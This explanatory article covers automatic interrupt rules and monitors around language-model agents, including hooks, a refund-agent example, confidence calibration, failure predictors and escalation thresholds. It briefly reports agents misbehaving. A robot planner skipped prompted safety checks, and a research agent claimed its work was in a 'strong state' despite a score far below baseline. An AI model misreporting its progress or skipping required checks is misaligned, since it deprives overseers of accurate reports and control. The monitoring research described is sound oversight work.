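# Automatic rules that interrupt language-model agents

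## What an interrupt rule around an agent is

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task with software tools, for example by searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. The model produces only text. A surrounding program reads the text, carries out the action it names and returns the result to the model, repeating this cycle until the task ends. An interrupt rule is ordinary code in that surrounding program, and it runs whether or not the model's output shows any sign of trouble. It halts or diverts the agent if it detects a certain condition during the cycle, such as a payment about to go to an unidentified customer.

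### The agent loop and its interception points

In each turn of the agent loop, the program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request and the record so far. The model replies with either a proposed action (normally a tool's name and its arguments in a fixed format) or a closing message. If the reply is an action, the program executes it, adds the result to the record and starts the next turn. The model is called the *planner* when it chooses steps, and the record of its reasoning, actions and results is called the *trajectory*. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) writes the planner's choice of action as $a_i = \Delta(u, s_i)$, where $u$ is the user's instruction and $s_i$ is the current state. What the program observes after the action yields the next state, $s_{i+1}$.

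The planner only proposes actions, and other code carries them out, so a builder can add a test before that code runs. A *monitor* is software outside the planner that reads the trajectory and decides whether to interrupt. It can do so at four natural places.

Before an action runs, the monitor has the proposed call with all its arguments and can still block it. Afterward, the action has taken effect, but the planner has not yet read the result, so the monitor can check the result, attach a warning or require a new plan. A change of state may also come from outside the agent at any moment, such as when a customer cancels or a battery runs low. When the planner marks the task as finished, the monitor can check whether it is and keep the task open if it isn't.

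Commercial agents already offer places for such rules. In Claude Code, a coding agent, users can attach their own code to named events. Anthropic's documentation lists events that fire before and after almost every tool call, and others that fire when the agent stops. The attached code receives a description of the event and can return a decision. One recipe in Anthropic's guide runs a formatting program after every file edit, so the file ends up formatted even if the model would not have run the formatter itself. This illustrates the principle, although the recipe doesn't interrupt the agent.

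### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools, which look up an order, verify the customer's identity by sending a code to the phone number on file, and issue a refund. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for £80 back. The planner produces a plan to look up the order, verify the customer, and then issue the refund. The shop has written three rules, each with its own *trigger*, the event or condition that makes the monitor act.

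- **Low confidence.** When the planner proposes the refund, the monitor obtains a number that estimates how likely it is that a refund is due. The number is 0.55 and the shop has set its limit at 0.8, so the monitor pauses the run and passes the case to a stronger model or a person.
- **A broken protocol.** The planner proposes the refund before the customer has entered the code. The monitor tests a *predicate*, a yes-or-no question about the current state: has this customer passed the identity check? The answer is no, and the monitor blocks the call.
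- **Conflicting information.** The order record comes back and shows that the courier delivered the parcel on Tuesday and a neighbour signed for it. The plan assumed a lost parcel. The monitor stops the run from continuing on the old plan and has the planner make a new one.

The first two rules run before an action, and the third runs after a result. The same shop could also run a rule when the state changes, such as when a human colleague refunds the order by hand while the agent is waiting for the code. Another rule could run at the end of the conversation and check the payment ledger for the refund if the agent has closed by promising that the money is on its way.

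These triggers are not equally reliable. The identity predicate reads a stored value, while the confidence trigger uses an estimate that may be too high or too low. The conflict trigger needs a way to detect that "delivered" contradicts "lost", which is easy when the record has a status field and much harder when the courier has typed a free-text note. Even the identity rule can cause a *false alarm*, an interrupt on a run that would have succeeded without it. For example, the customer may have already proved her identity by telephone, in a system that the monitor does not read.

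Designs also differ in what follows a refusal. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, describes a pattern named "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The program lists the actions a task permits, refuses any other proposal with a stated reason, and includes the outcome in the next call so that the model can correct itself. A limit on the number of steps ends the loop. Other designs pass the case to a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that suspends the agent until a higher authority answers, so the shop needs somewhere to store a half-finished refund while it waits.

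### A request to the model and a rule in code

The shop could instead add "always verify the customer before issuing a refund" to the prompt. A capable model will usually comply, but Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-as-Code* why a prompt cannot guarantee it. Every output of a language model is sampled from a probability distribution, including those that determine what happens next. Better wording makes the right step more likely but not certain, whereas a branch in a program runs exactly when its condition holds. In their example, the task is to fetch and summarise eight web pages. A three-line loop processes all eight, while a model in charge of its own loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early.

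If the planner follows the instruction in 99.5% of cases and the shop handles 2,000 refunds a week, about ten refunds a week go to unverified customers. That might be tolerable if the lapses were random, but they may not be, because a fraudster can keep trying different stories until one works.

Qi and colleagues go further than interrupt rules and want the program to control the whole loop, calling the model only where a step needs judgement. They accept that a model-driven loop may suit exploratory work without a known structure. An interrupt layer is a compromise between program-driven and model-driven loops, in which the planner chooses the steps but code can block them. This seems sensible for customer service, where people change the subject or ask about two orders at once. The shop would struggle to write every conversation as a program, but it can write down the one sequence of steps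 that must always hold.

A veto of this kind is an *enforced check*, which can stop a step. An *advisory check* only reports its result to the planner, which may ignore it just as it may ignore an instruction in the prompt. An enforced check still has to cover every route to the effect; a guard on the refund tool achieves little if the agent can also issue store credit. Its predicate also needs a trustworthy source. The rule is sound if the verification tool sets the value, but if the monitor searches the trajectory for the planner's statement that it has verified the customer, the code may enforce a false claim. In the confidence trigger, the code reliably compares a number with 0.8, but that number is still a guess.

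### Hybrid agents and execution monitors

The idea of a fast layer that can overrule a slow planner is much older than language models. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the early 1980s most AI researchers divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. Rodney Brooks challenged this view in the mid-1980s with the subsumption architecture, which built behaviour from layers of simple reactions. Researchers came to distinguish *deliberative* agents, which reason over an internal model of the world, from *reactive* agents, which use condition-action rules to map situations directly to actions. Lassiter and Bent (2026) summarise the standard complaints about both in *Defining AI Agents*: an accurate symbolic model is hard to build in time to be useful, and a purely reactive agent can cope only with situations its designer foresaw. *Hybrid* agents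 combine a reactive layer with a deliberative one.

In an early example, *TouringMachines*, Ferguson (1992) built simulated vehicles that had to reach a destination on time in traffic. Each vehicle had a reactive layer for sudden events, a planning layer for routes, and a modelling layer that predicted what other vehicles would do and where goals would clash. The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* reproduce a typical reactive rule, for avoiding kerbs. It tests whether a kerb is in front, whether the vehicle is moving and whether the gap between them has fallen below a threshold.

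All three layers ran at the same time, and each could submit one command per time slice. The vehicle could carry out only one, so Ferguson added control rules at both ends of the slice. *Censor* rules removed selected sensor readings before a particular layer received them, and *suppressor* rules removed selected commands before they reached the wheels. The reactive layer could override the vehicle's plan, so a vehicle waiting at a red light would drive through it if about to be hit from behind. But when a vehicle intended to overtake, a suppressor rule removed the reactive layer's command to steer away from the lane marking, because overtaking requires crossing it.

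The overtaking case matters to anyone adding interrupts to an agent today because it shows that a reflex that is right in general can spoil a sound plan. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, judges that hybrid systems usually fail through poor coordination, such as unclear authority between layers, rather than through a fault in either layer. A refund agent that proposes the same blocked refund ten times in a row has this problem, because nobody specified when a block should lead to a referral to a person. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that current work on agents overlooks decades of earlier research, which seems fair here. However, Ferguson's rules could test directly whether the vehicle intended to overtake because the plan was a data structure, whereas a language model's plan is often a paragraph of prose that a monitor must first interpret.

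The other ancestor is computer security, which gives a more exact account of what a monitor can enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. His example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, which a two-state machine enforces. The first state allows everything. A file read moves the machine to the second state, which has no transition for a send, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message. The shop's identity rule uses the same kind of machine in reverse. The machine starts in a state with no transition for a refund, and a successful identity check moves it to a state that has one.

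Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*. These are, roughly, requirements that nothing bad ever happens, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps and no later step can repair it. One example is "No refund before verification." The requirement "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer might still come no matter how long the customer has waited. Adding a deadline makes it one, although terminating a late agent does not produce the answer.

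Two other observations in the paper also apply to agents. Several monitors running together enforce all of their policies at once, so a builder can write rules one at a time. A monitor that enforces a strict policy also enforces any weaker policy it implies, and the strictest monitor forbids everything. The shop could satisfy its identity rule by blocking all refunds, so a count of prevented violations is poor evidence that an interrupt layer works well. Schneider's result helps little with the confidence trigger, because the steps so far may not show whether a refund is due.

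Terminating the program is a blunt response in a customer-service conversation. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extends the theory to monitors that can suppress a single action, or insert others, while the program continues. The shop's monitor could drop the premature refund call or run the identity check first.

### When the planner has to check for itself

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the prompt governed much of how the planner reacted to events. The planner was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model since overtaken by newer ones. It controlled Mobipick, an indoor robot with an arm, and Valdemar, an agricultural vehicle tested in simulation. The planner could act, record its reflections, or request a snapshot of the robot's surroundings. It found out about unexpected events, such as an emergency stop, by calling a tool that reported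 any events since the last check. The prompt specified when to call this tool and gave worked examples.

The planner called the tool irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession, and repeated changes to the prompt did not fix this. The prompt also told Mobipick to check for free space before putting an object down, but in some runs it put the object down without checking. The team often had to state safety-critical constraints in several parts of the prompt, and still saw occasional violations.

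This evidence is useful but limited. The experiments were demonstrations, and the paper gives no rate of missed checks. It tested one planner model, on a low reasoning setting, with no comparison run in which code made the checks. The study shows that irregular compliance occurs in a working robot system and can persist after the instructions are reworded, but it leaves open how often a newer model would miss checks. In one episode, an emergency stop worked without relying on the planner's compliance. Mobipick was about to make a grasp that would have driven its arm into the table when the user pressed the stop. The arm could no longer move, whatever the planner proposed. The planner detected the stop at its next event check and waited for the user to release it.

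A builder could fix the irregular checks with one line of code that polls for events after every action, but the planner could still react late. In another experiment, the team started Valdemar with a low battery that drained quickly. In repeated trials, the planner interrupted the round, sent the robot back to the shelter to charge, and then resumed where it had left off. But it could react only between actions, so if the battery crossed the threshold just after a long drive began, the robot might keep moving away from the shelter until the drive ended.

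Lima and colleagues trace this to the tools available to builders. They write that most current agent frameworks offer neither hard preemption of arbitrary tool calls "nor a uniform interruption primitive", meaning a standard way to halt whatever is running. To react at any time, a system has to detect events during an action, and the action has to be cancellable. Alternatively, builders can split long actions into short segments with a checkpoint after each. Both options add coordination work.

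This gap would seldom matter to the shop, because a single refund takes a moment and the check belongs before it. But if the shop gave the agent a tool that refunds 300 orders in one call, and the fraud team raised an alarm at the fortieth order, the monitor could not stop the remaining 260 refunds unless the tool paused between batches to look for a halt signal.

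## Measuring an agent's confidence during a task

The refund agent's confidence rule paused a run because the confidence signal was 0.55, below the threshold of 0.8. A *confidence signal* is a number that estimates how likely the agent is to be right or to succeed. A monitor can get one by prompting the model for it, reading the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or repeating the step and counting how often the answers agree. It can also prompt a second model for an estimate, or count errors and repetitions in the trajectory. Each of these results can be converted to a number between 0 and 1, but 0.8 from one source may mean something quite different from 0.8 from another.

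### Calibration and ranking

A signal is *calibrated* if its numbers match what happens: among all the steps it rates at 0.8, 80% turn out to be right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the departure from this. The tester sorts the steps into bins by rating, finds the gap in each bin between the average rating and the share of steps that were right, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

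$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of steps, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of those that were right and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average rating.

Suppose the shop checks 100 past steps by hand. Of the 60 steps rated 0.9, 45 were right, a share of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. Of the 40 steps rated 0.6, 24 were right, which matches the rating exactly. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. This average understates the error among the steps that pass the shop's limit of 0.8, because all of the error is in the steps rated 0.9. A quarter of those steps were wrong, while the shop would expect a tenth from their rating.

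Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that the figure also depends on how the tester draws the bins and that small samples inflate it.

A signal can also be good at ranking right steps above wrong ones. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right step has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right step is rated above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The shop's 69 right steps and 31 wrong ones form 2,139 pairs. The right step has the higher rating in 720 pairs and the lower rating in 360, and 1,059 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.58.

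AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the shop replaced every 0.9 with 0.2 and every 0.6 with 0.1, the AUROC would still be 0.58, but the ECE would rise to 0.53. If it replaced only the 0.9s, with 0.75, the ECE would fall to zero and the AUROC would stay at 0.58. A signal that rated every step at 0.69 would be perfectly calibrated on these data but useless, because any limit would stop every step or none.

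The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Both faults raise it, so lower is better. It is 0.222 for the original ratings, 0.214 for a constant rating of 0.69 and 0.209 for the corrected ratings. The ratings are therefore slightly worse than a constant before correction and slightly better after it.

A builder with a few hundred labelled cases can usually fix calibration by fitting a curve that maps each confidence rating to how often steps with that rating were correct. Such a curve cannot improve how well the ratings rank correct steps above incorrect ones, because it gives all steps with the same old rating the same new one.

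### Asking the model

*Stated confidence* is the probability a model attaches to each action when prompted to do so. It takes less compute than any other signal, adding only a few tokens, and works with any model. Lin and colleagues describe the usual faults: the probabilities are high, round numbers, and they can shift towards what the model's conversation partner seems to want.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since overtaken, on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large code changes. A second agent built on the same model examined the work and estimated the chance of success. Estimates made after the work was finished averaged 73% for GPT, which succeeded on 35% of tasks, 77% for Gemini, which succeeded on 22%, and 61% for Claude, which succeeded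 on 27%.

The estimates taken during the run matter more for an interrupt. Kaddour and colleagues collected them a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude's average estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.17, and its confidence declined in 97% of its runs. But the averages for successful and failed runs stayed within 0.05 of each other. A monitor that interrupted runs when confidence fell would have stopped nearly all of Claude's runs, including successful ones.

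Prompting the reviewing agent to look for bugs improved its calibration somewhat. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the new prompt lowered confidence about equally on good and bad patches, so it gave no benefit that rescaling the original estimates could not. Refitting those estimates with a logistic curve brought ECE down to 0.01 with no extra model calls. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on bad patches, which suggests that they became better at ranking good patches above bad ones, although 100 tasks were too few to establish this.

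Builders who can train their model, rather than only access it through a vendor's interface, can also teach it to state its confidence more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating, at each step, a confidence that matched the eventual outcome of the whole task. In three simulated environments, training on recorded runs raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Training on live runs in one of these environments cut ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success.

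### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. The probabilities of the chosen tokens give a score for the output as a whole, usually the average log-probability:

$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by $L$ keeps long outputs from scoring badly just because they are long.

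*Entropy*, $-\sum p \log p$, measures how widely the probability spreads over the candidates at one position. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 0.90. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy would be about 0.39.

These numbers require no extra model call, but the vendor has to release them. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek did so through one of their interfaces, and that entropy computed from the returned tokens is probably slightly lower than the true value.

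The larger problem is that token probabilities don't reliably show whether the content is correct. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses them only as inputs to a further estimate, because a model can give high probability to fluent text that is wrong. A correct fact can also get low token probabilities when the probability is split among several ways of phrasing it. In a tool call that issues a refund, most tokens are the tool's name, field labels and punctuation, which are all nearly certain, so an average over the whole call can hide a doubtful order number. The shop would probably do better to score only the order number and the amount.

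An uncertain step early in a run can also matter more than a confident final one. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) therefore collects log-probabilities from every step, whereas earlier methods typically scored only the last action. Because its score uses features of the complete run, it is better suited to deciding whether to accept the work than whether to interrupt it.

### Repeating the step or asking a critic

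The monitor can sample the planner's next step several times, without executing any of the proposals, and use the share that agree as the confidence score. The shop's 0.55 could mean that 11 of 20 samples proposed the refund. For free text, *semantic entropy* groups answers that mean the same thing and then computes entropy over the groups, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement.

Drawing 20 samples takes about 20 times as much computation as drawing one, and agreement is harder to define for actions than for sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, and that identical calls may return different results once the environment has changed. The samples can also all make the same mistake. If the courier recorded the delivery against the wrong order, all 20 samples are based on the same false record.

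Semantic entropy can be better at ranking than the probability of the output sequence, but worse calibrated. In tests with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.62 for sequence probability. The ECE was 0.45 for semantic entropy and 0.29 for sequence probability.

A *critic* is a separate model that reads the trajectory and scores it. The simplest critic is a general model with a prompt. Training a critic requires labels for intermediate steps. One method, described by Lin and colleagues, is to start many continuations from the same intermediate state and record the fraction that succeed. That fraction estimates the chance of success from that state, which is what an interrupt rule needs, but producing it takes many runs in an environment that can be reset.

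Critics tend to accept work that looks tidy. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' cases, a one-line patch added a field to a list, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it found that a later function dropped the field from the output, and the patch did fail. Using another vendor's model as the critic does not reliably fix this, since Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. A critic that predicts failure well may also fail to prevent it, which is an issue for testing interrupts.

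### Counting what happens in the run

Trajectory features take almost no extra computation, because the monitor already has the record of the run. One rule in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) fires when an agent makes the same call with the same arguments at least three times in five actions and at least two of those actions return errors. Other features include the number of turns, message length, the variety of tools and the number of error words.

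Each of these signs has an innocent explanation in some runs. An agent that checks three times whether the customer has entered the code is waiting, so the rule also requires errors. Run length is also an unreliable sign. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on 9,374 coding runs in which failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent. The relationship often reversed when that work compared different agents on the same task.

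A contradicted assumption is a more specific sign of trouble. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning research, describes an agent that wrote "Returns should improve substantially" before the returns came in near zero. It later said its work was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. A monitor could have caught this failure by comparing two numbers, but not by relying on the agent's stated confidence. It can make that comparison only if the agent makes a checkable prediction and the monitor stores it.

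### Step ratings and the whole run

Most of these signals rate a single step, but the shop cares whether the whole case ends well. Multiplying the step ratings (ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60) can give the wrong probability for the whole task, even if every rating is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps and both succeed only if the coin lands heads. Each step deserves a rating of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

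The product is also valid only if no later step can repair an earlier failure. Agents routinely retry failed calls, so a low-rated step may do no lasting harm.

One way to measure confidence is to estimate the chance of final success at each step of a run and compare those estimates with the final outcomes. Lin and colleagues did this with four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Testers should also check early and late steps separately, because in a pooled average, overconfidence late in a run can cancel out underconfidence early on.

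### How tools change confidence

Giving a model a tool can change how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model: one that answered from memory, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained with reinforcement learning to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. Xuan and colleagues then averaged each version's stated confidence on the questions that all three got wrong.

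| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool by prompt | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, which Xuan and colleagues attribute to noisy retrieved text that can seem to support an answer without settling it. The code interpreter lowered that confidence, and they attribute this to the definite feedback from running code.

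The effect has the same direction in all five sets of questions, but the design cannot fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because only the factual questions came with search and only the mathematics questions came with Python. Python also helps only modestly. A model that states a confidence of 0.87 on answers that are all wrong is still badly overconfident, and a confidence limit of 0.8 would let most of those answers through.

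The same team reduced the problem by training search agents with a reward for calibration. A correct answer earned at least 1 point at any stated confidence, while a wrong answer earned at most 0, with a penalty that grew with the square of the confidence. This gap kept the model from gaining by giving a wrong answer with low confidence. Training cut ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17% in relative terms.

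The refund agent's order lookup is more like a search tool than a Python interpreter, because it may return incomplete or outdated information. If the shop later adds a search over its help pages, it should measure the signal again before trusting the old limit.

### A bad run or a hard task

Many researchers combine trajectory features into a *failure predictor*, a classifier trained on past runs to estimate whether the current one will fail. Published AUROC values are often between 0.85 and 0.94. According to two studies from autumn 2026, much of this performance, which seems high enough for an interrupt rule, comes from recognising hard tasks. The studies share an author, Wesley Assunção, so they are not fully independent.

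Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues open with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignored the run and gave every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, would have an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because all ten attempts would have the same score. A monitor therefore could not use it to decide which attempt to stop, though a manager could use it to decide which task to give to someone else.

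The study found the same effect at a larger scale. It assembled four collections of coding and other agent runs in which the same model had attempted the same task repeatedly. In the two it presented as examples, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate the usual AUROC compared runs of different tasks. On 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, a score based only on the model's record on each task had an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.5, which is chance level, among runs of the same task. A predictor that read the first five turns scored 0.69 overall and 0.54 within tasks.

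Other methods did little better early in the run. EarlyEval, a published monitor, scored between 0.49 and 0.52 within tasks after one step. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations, and so require access to the model, averaged about 0.51. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe the early signal as weak rather than absent because their test of activations on one model ruled out values above about 0.55 but could not rule out smaller effects.

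The signal improves as a run proceeds. On a fixed set of Llama runs that all lasted at least ten turns, AUROC within tasks rose from 0.51 at the first turn to 0.60 at the tenth. The signal was also stronger for weaker models. Among 17 models in another collection, the value was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. If that pattern holds, a predictor tuned on the current model may become much less useful after an upgrade to a stronger one.

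Some of the apparent success of earlier predictors came from a flaw in testing. Researchers often evaluate a predictor at a set fraction of the run, such as 25%, but that point can't be identified during a live run because it depends on the final length. Testing there also gives the predictor information about that length. One published method scored 0.63 within tasks at the 25% mark, but 0.57 at a fixed turn that gave it a similar amount of the run. Kaddour and colleagues also placed their checks at fractions of the run, but still found almost no useful signal.

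To find out how good a predictor would need to be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and simulated monitors of varying accuracy. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. That range comes from one collection of runs and applies to stopping a run, which is a drastic response. A response that uses fewer resources, such as an extra check, might be worthwhile at lower accuracy, depending on the tradeoffs involved in setting a threshold.

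*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) adds model strength as a third explanation for failure. The study used 3,492 runs by seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, with one attempt per model and issue. A difficulty score based on how often 16 other models failed an issue reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors that read the trajectory.

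Shi and Assunção then compared runs of different models on the same issue. The predictors scored about 0.61, while the model's identity alone scored 0.72. The predictors ranked about 68% of pairs correctly when the generally weaker model had failed, but only 42%, worse than chance, when the stronger model had failed and the weaker one had succeeded. They had apparently learned to recognize each model's style and which models tend to fail. The improvement from adding their scores to issue difficulty and model identity was statistically equivalent to zero.

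The cause of a failure determines which response can help. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with a model that solves easy issues 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, with equal numbers of each. Hard issues account for 90% of its failures, and a retry fixes only 10% of those. The other failures are bad runs on easy issues, and a retry fixes 90% of them. A predictor that recognises hard issues therefore triggers retries mostly where they rarely work.

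Bad runs exist in real data, but current predictors don't identify them well. In a smaller set of repeated attempts by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. Shi and Assunção tested fairly simple text classifiers on one benchmark. A better predictor is still possible, but its builder would have to show that it predicts outcomes better among runs of the same task.

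A difficulty score is still useful before the run starts. In one of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' replays, choosing tasks by expected success and token use solved 162 tasks with 2 million tokens, while taking them in order solved 53. The shop could likewise send disputed deliveries with long courier notes straight to a person.

### When the alarm never switches off

Some monitors add up signs of trouble over the run and trigger when the total crosses a limit. Modgil tested an elaborate version, a program that scores 18 emotions from 0 to 1. It read each action of a coding agent and updated its scores for frustration, confusion and other emotions that a human developer might feel in the same position. One rule called for a pause whenever frustration reached 0.7.

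In five runs of 28 to 59 actions, the frustration score passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st actions and stayed there until the end. Three threshold rules of this kind fired on 39% to 83% of all actions. The alarm alerted the operator to a change at most once, and after that it carried no information. Modgil called this the *state saturation trap* and at first blamed the agents, which seemed to accumulate frustration without recovering.

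An erratum in the second version withdraws that explanation. The program was meant to let emotions fade with time, but the replays set the elapsed time between actions to zero, so they never faded. The eight rules that read the agent's actions couldn't lower frustration either. All 221 signals they produced on the five runs raised it or left it unchanged, although language suggesting recovery appeared in 21 of 218 steps. The reported firing rates are still correct, but they came from a faulty program. A running total that can only rise will eventually cross any limit within its range, whatever the agent does.

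Modgil's follow-up, *Bistable by Construction* (2026), switched the fading on and found that the alarm then depended on how quickly the agent worked, because the emotions faded with elapsed time. With short gaps between steps the alarm was still almost constant, and with long gaps it never fired. Real agents had a median gap of 1.53 seconds, which fell in the range where the alarm was almost constant. A slower network connection could therefore stop the alarm without any change in the agent's behaviour.

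One rule fired only when the state rose past the limit, and could not fire again until the state had fallen well below it. This rule produced zero to three alarms per run, which is few enough to read, but the count does not show whether the alarms came at the right moments.

Modgil also tested language models as judges of when to interrupt an agent, using one run of 56 actions. The judges could recommend that the agent pause, reflect or clarify. GPT-5.4-mini never recommended any of these. GPT-5.4 almost never did when it saw only the last three thoughts, but when it saw the full record, it recommended each of the three on between 14% and 32% of actions. Using GPT-5.4 to judge the run under both conditions cost $13.87.

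Modgil used F1 to score the judges against one annotator's labels. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of labelled moments that the judge caught, and a perfect score is 1. A Claude model got the best score in the final comparison, 0.22. The same configuration had scored 0.55 in an earlier attempt, so neither number is reliable.

The labels for where to interrupt were unreliable. Three annotators followed the same written instructions and flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions, but all three never flagged the same action. *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.047 for where to interrupt, far below the usual minimum of 0.667. One run and three people are too few to establish how much annotators disagree in general, but the disagreement here is enough to make a single person's labels a poor target for tuning a monitor.

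## Setting the threshold for interrupting

The shop set its limit at 0.8, a round number, without any calculation. To work out a better limit, it needs only the cost of having a person review a case and the loss when the agent acts wrongly. A business can usually estimate both roughly, even though people may disagree about when to interrupt an agent, as Modgil's annotators did.

### The cost-ratio rule

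Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed step is right, $c_r$ the cost of a review and $c_e$ the cost of an error. Letting the step run costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average, while a review costs $c_r$ every time. Escalation is cheaper when $c_r < (1-p)\,c_e$, which rearranges to

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

Suppose a review costs the shop £10 and a wrong refund costs it £40 on average. The threshold is then 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. At the agent's confidence of 0.55, issuing the refund has an expected cost of 0.45 × £40 = £18, so the £10 review is better. At 0.85 the expected cost would be £6, so the monitor should let the refund through. The old limit of 0.8 would be right if an error cost five times as much as a review.

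The threshold should vary with the sum at stake, because it depends only on the ratio of the review's cost to the possible loss. If the shop would lose the full £80 on the missing parcel, the threshold is 1 − 10/80 = 0.875. For a £12 refund it is 0.17, and for a refund under £10, a £10 review is never worth its cost. The proposed call already includes the amount, so the monitor can compute a threshold for each case.

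DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost when the probabilities are calibrated. Their model assumes that a review always produces the right answer. If the reviewer is right only with probability $q$, a review adds an expected error cost of $(1-q)\,c_e$, and the threshold drops to $q - c_r/c_e$. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time lowers the shop's threshold from 0.75 to 0.70, and an overworked reviewer who makes more mistakes lowers it further.

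### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the agent's true chance of being right is 0.66, but the confidence signal is 0.76. Because the signal is above the 0.75 threshold, the monitor lets the refund go ahead, at an expected cost of 0.34 × £40 = £13.60 instead of £10 for a review. Underconfidence of the same size is just as expensive here. If the true chance is 0.84 and the signal is 0.74, the shop pays £10 for a review when going ahead would have had an expected cost of £6.40.

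A signal that is always 0.10 too high turns a threshold of 0.75 into an effective threshold of 0.65. The monitor then makes the wrong choice on every case between those two values, and only on those cases. The loss from the bias therefore depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. According to DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem, expected loss rises with the size of the bias, in either direction.

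The shop could cancel a constant bias by raising its limit to 0.85, but real biases are larger and less regular. If the 38-point overestimate that Kaddour and colleagues found in GPT-5.2-Codex applied uniformly, a limit of 0.75 would in effect be 0.37.

### The thresholds models already have

Some builders let the planner decide, instructing it to ask for help when it is unsure. The planner then applies an implicit threshold that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, none of them among today's strongest.

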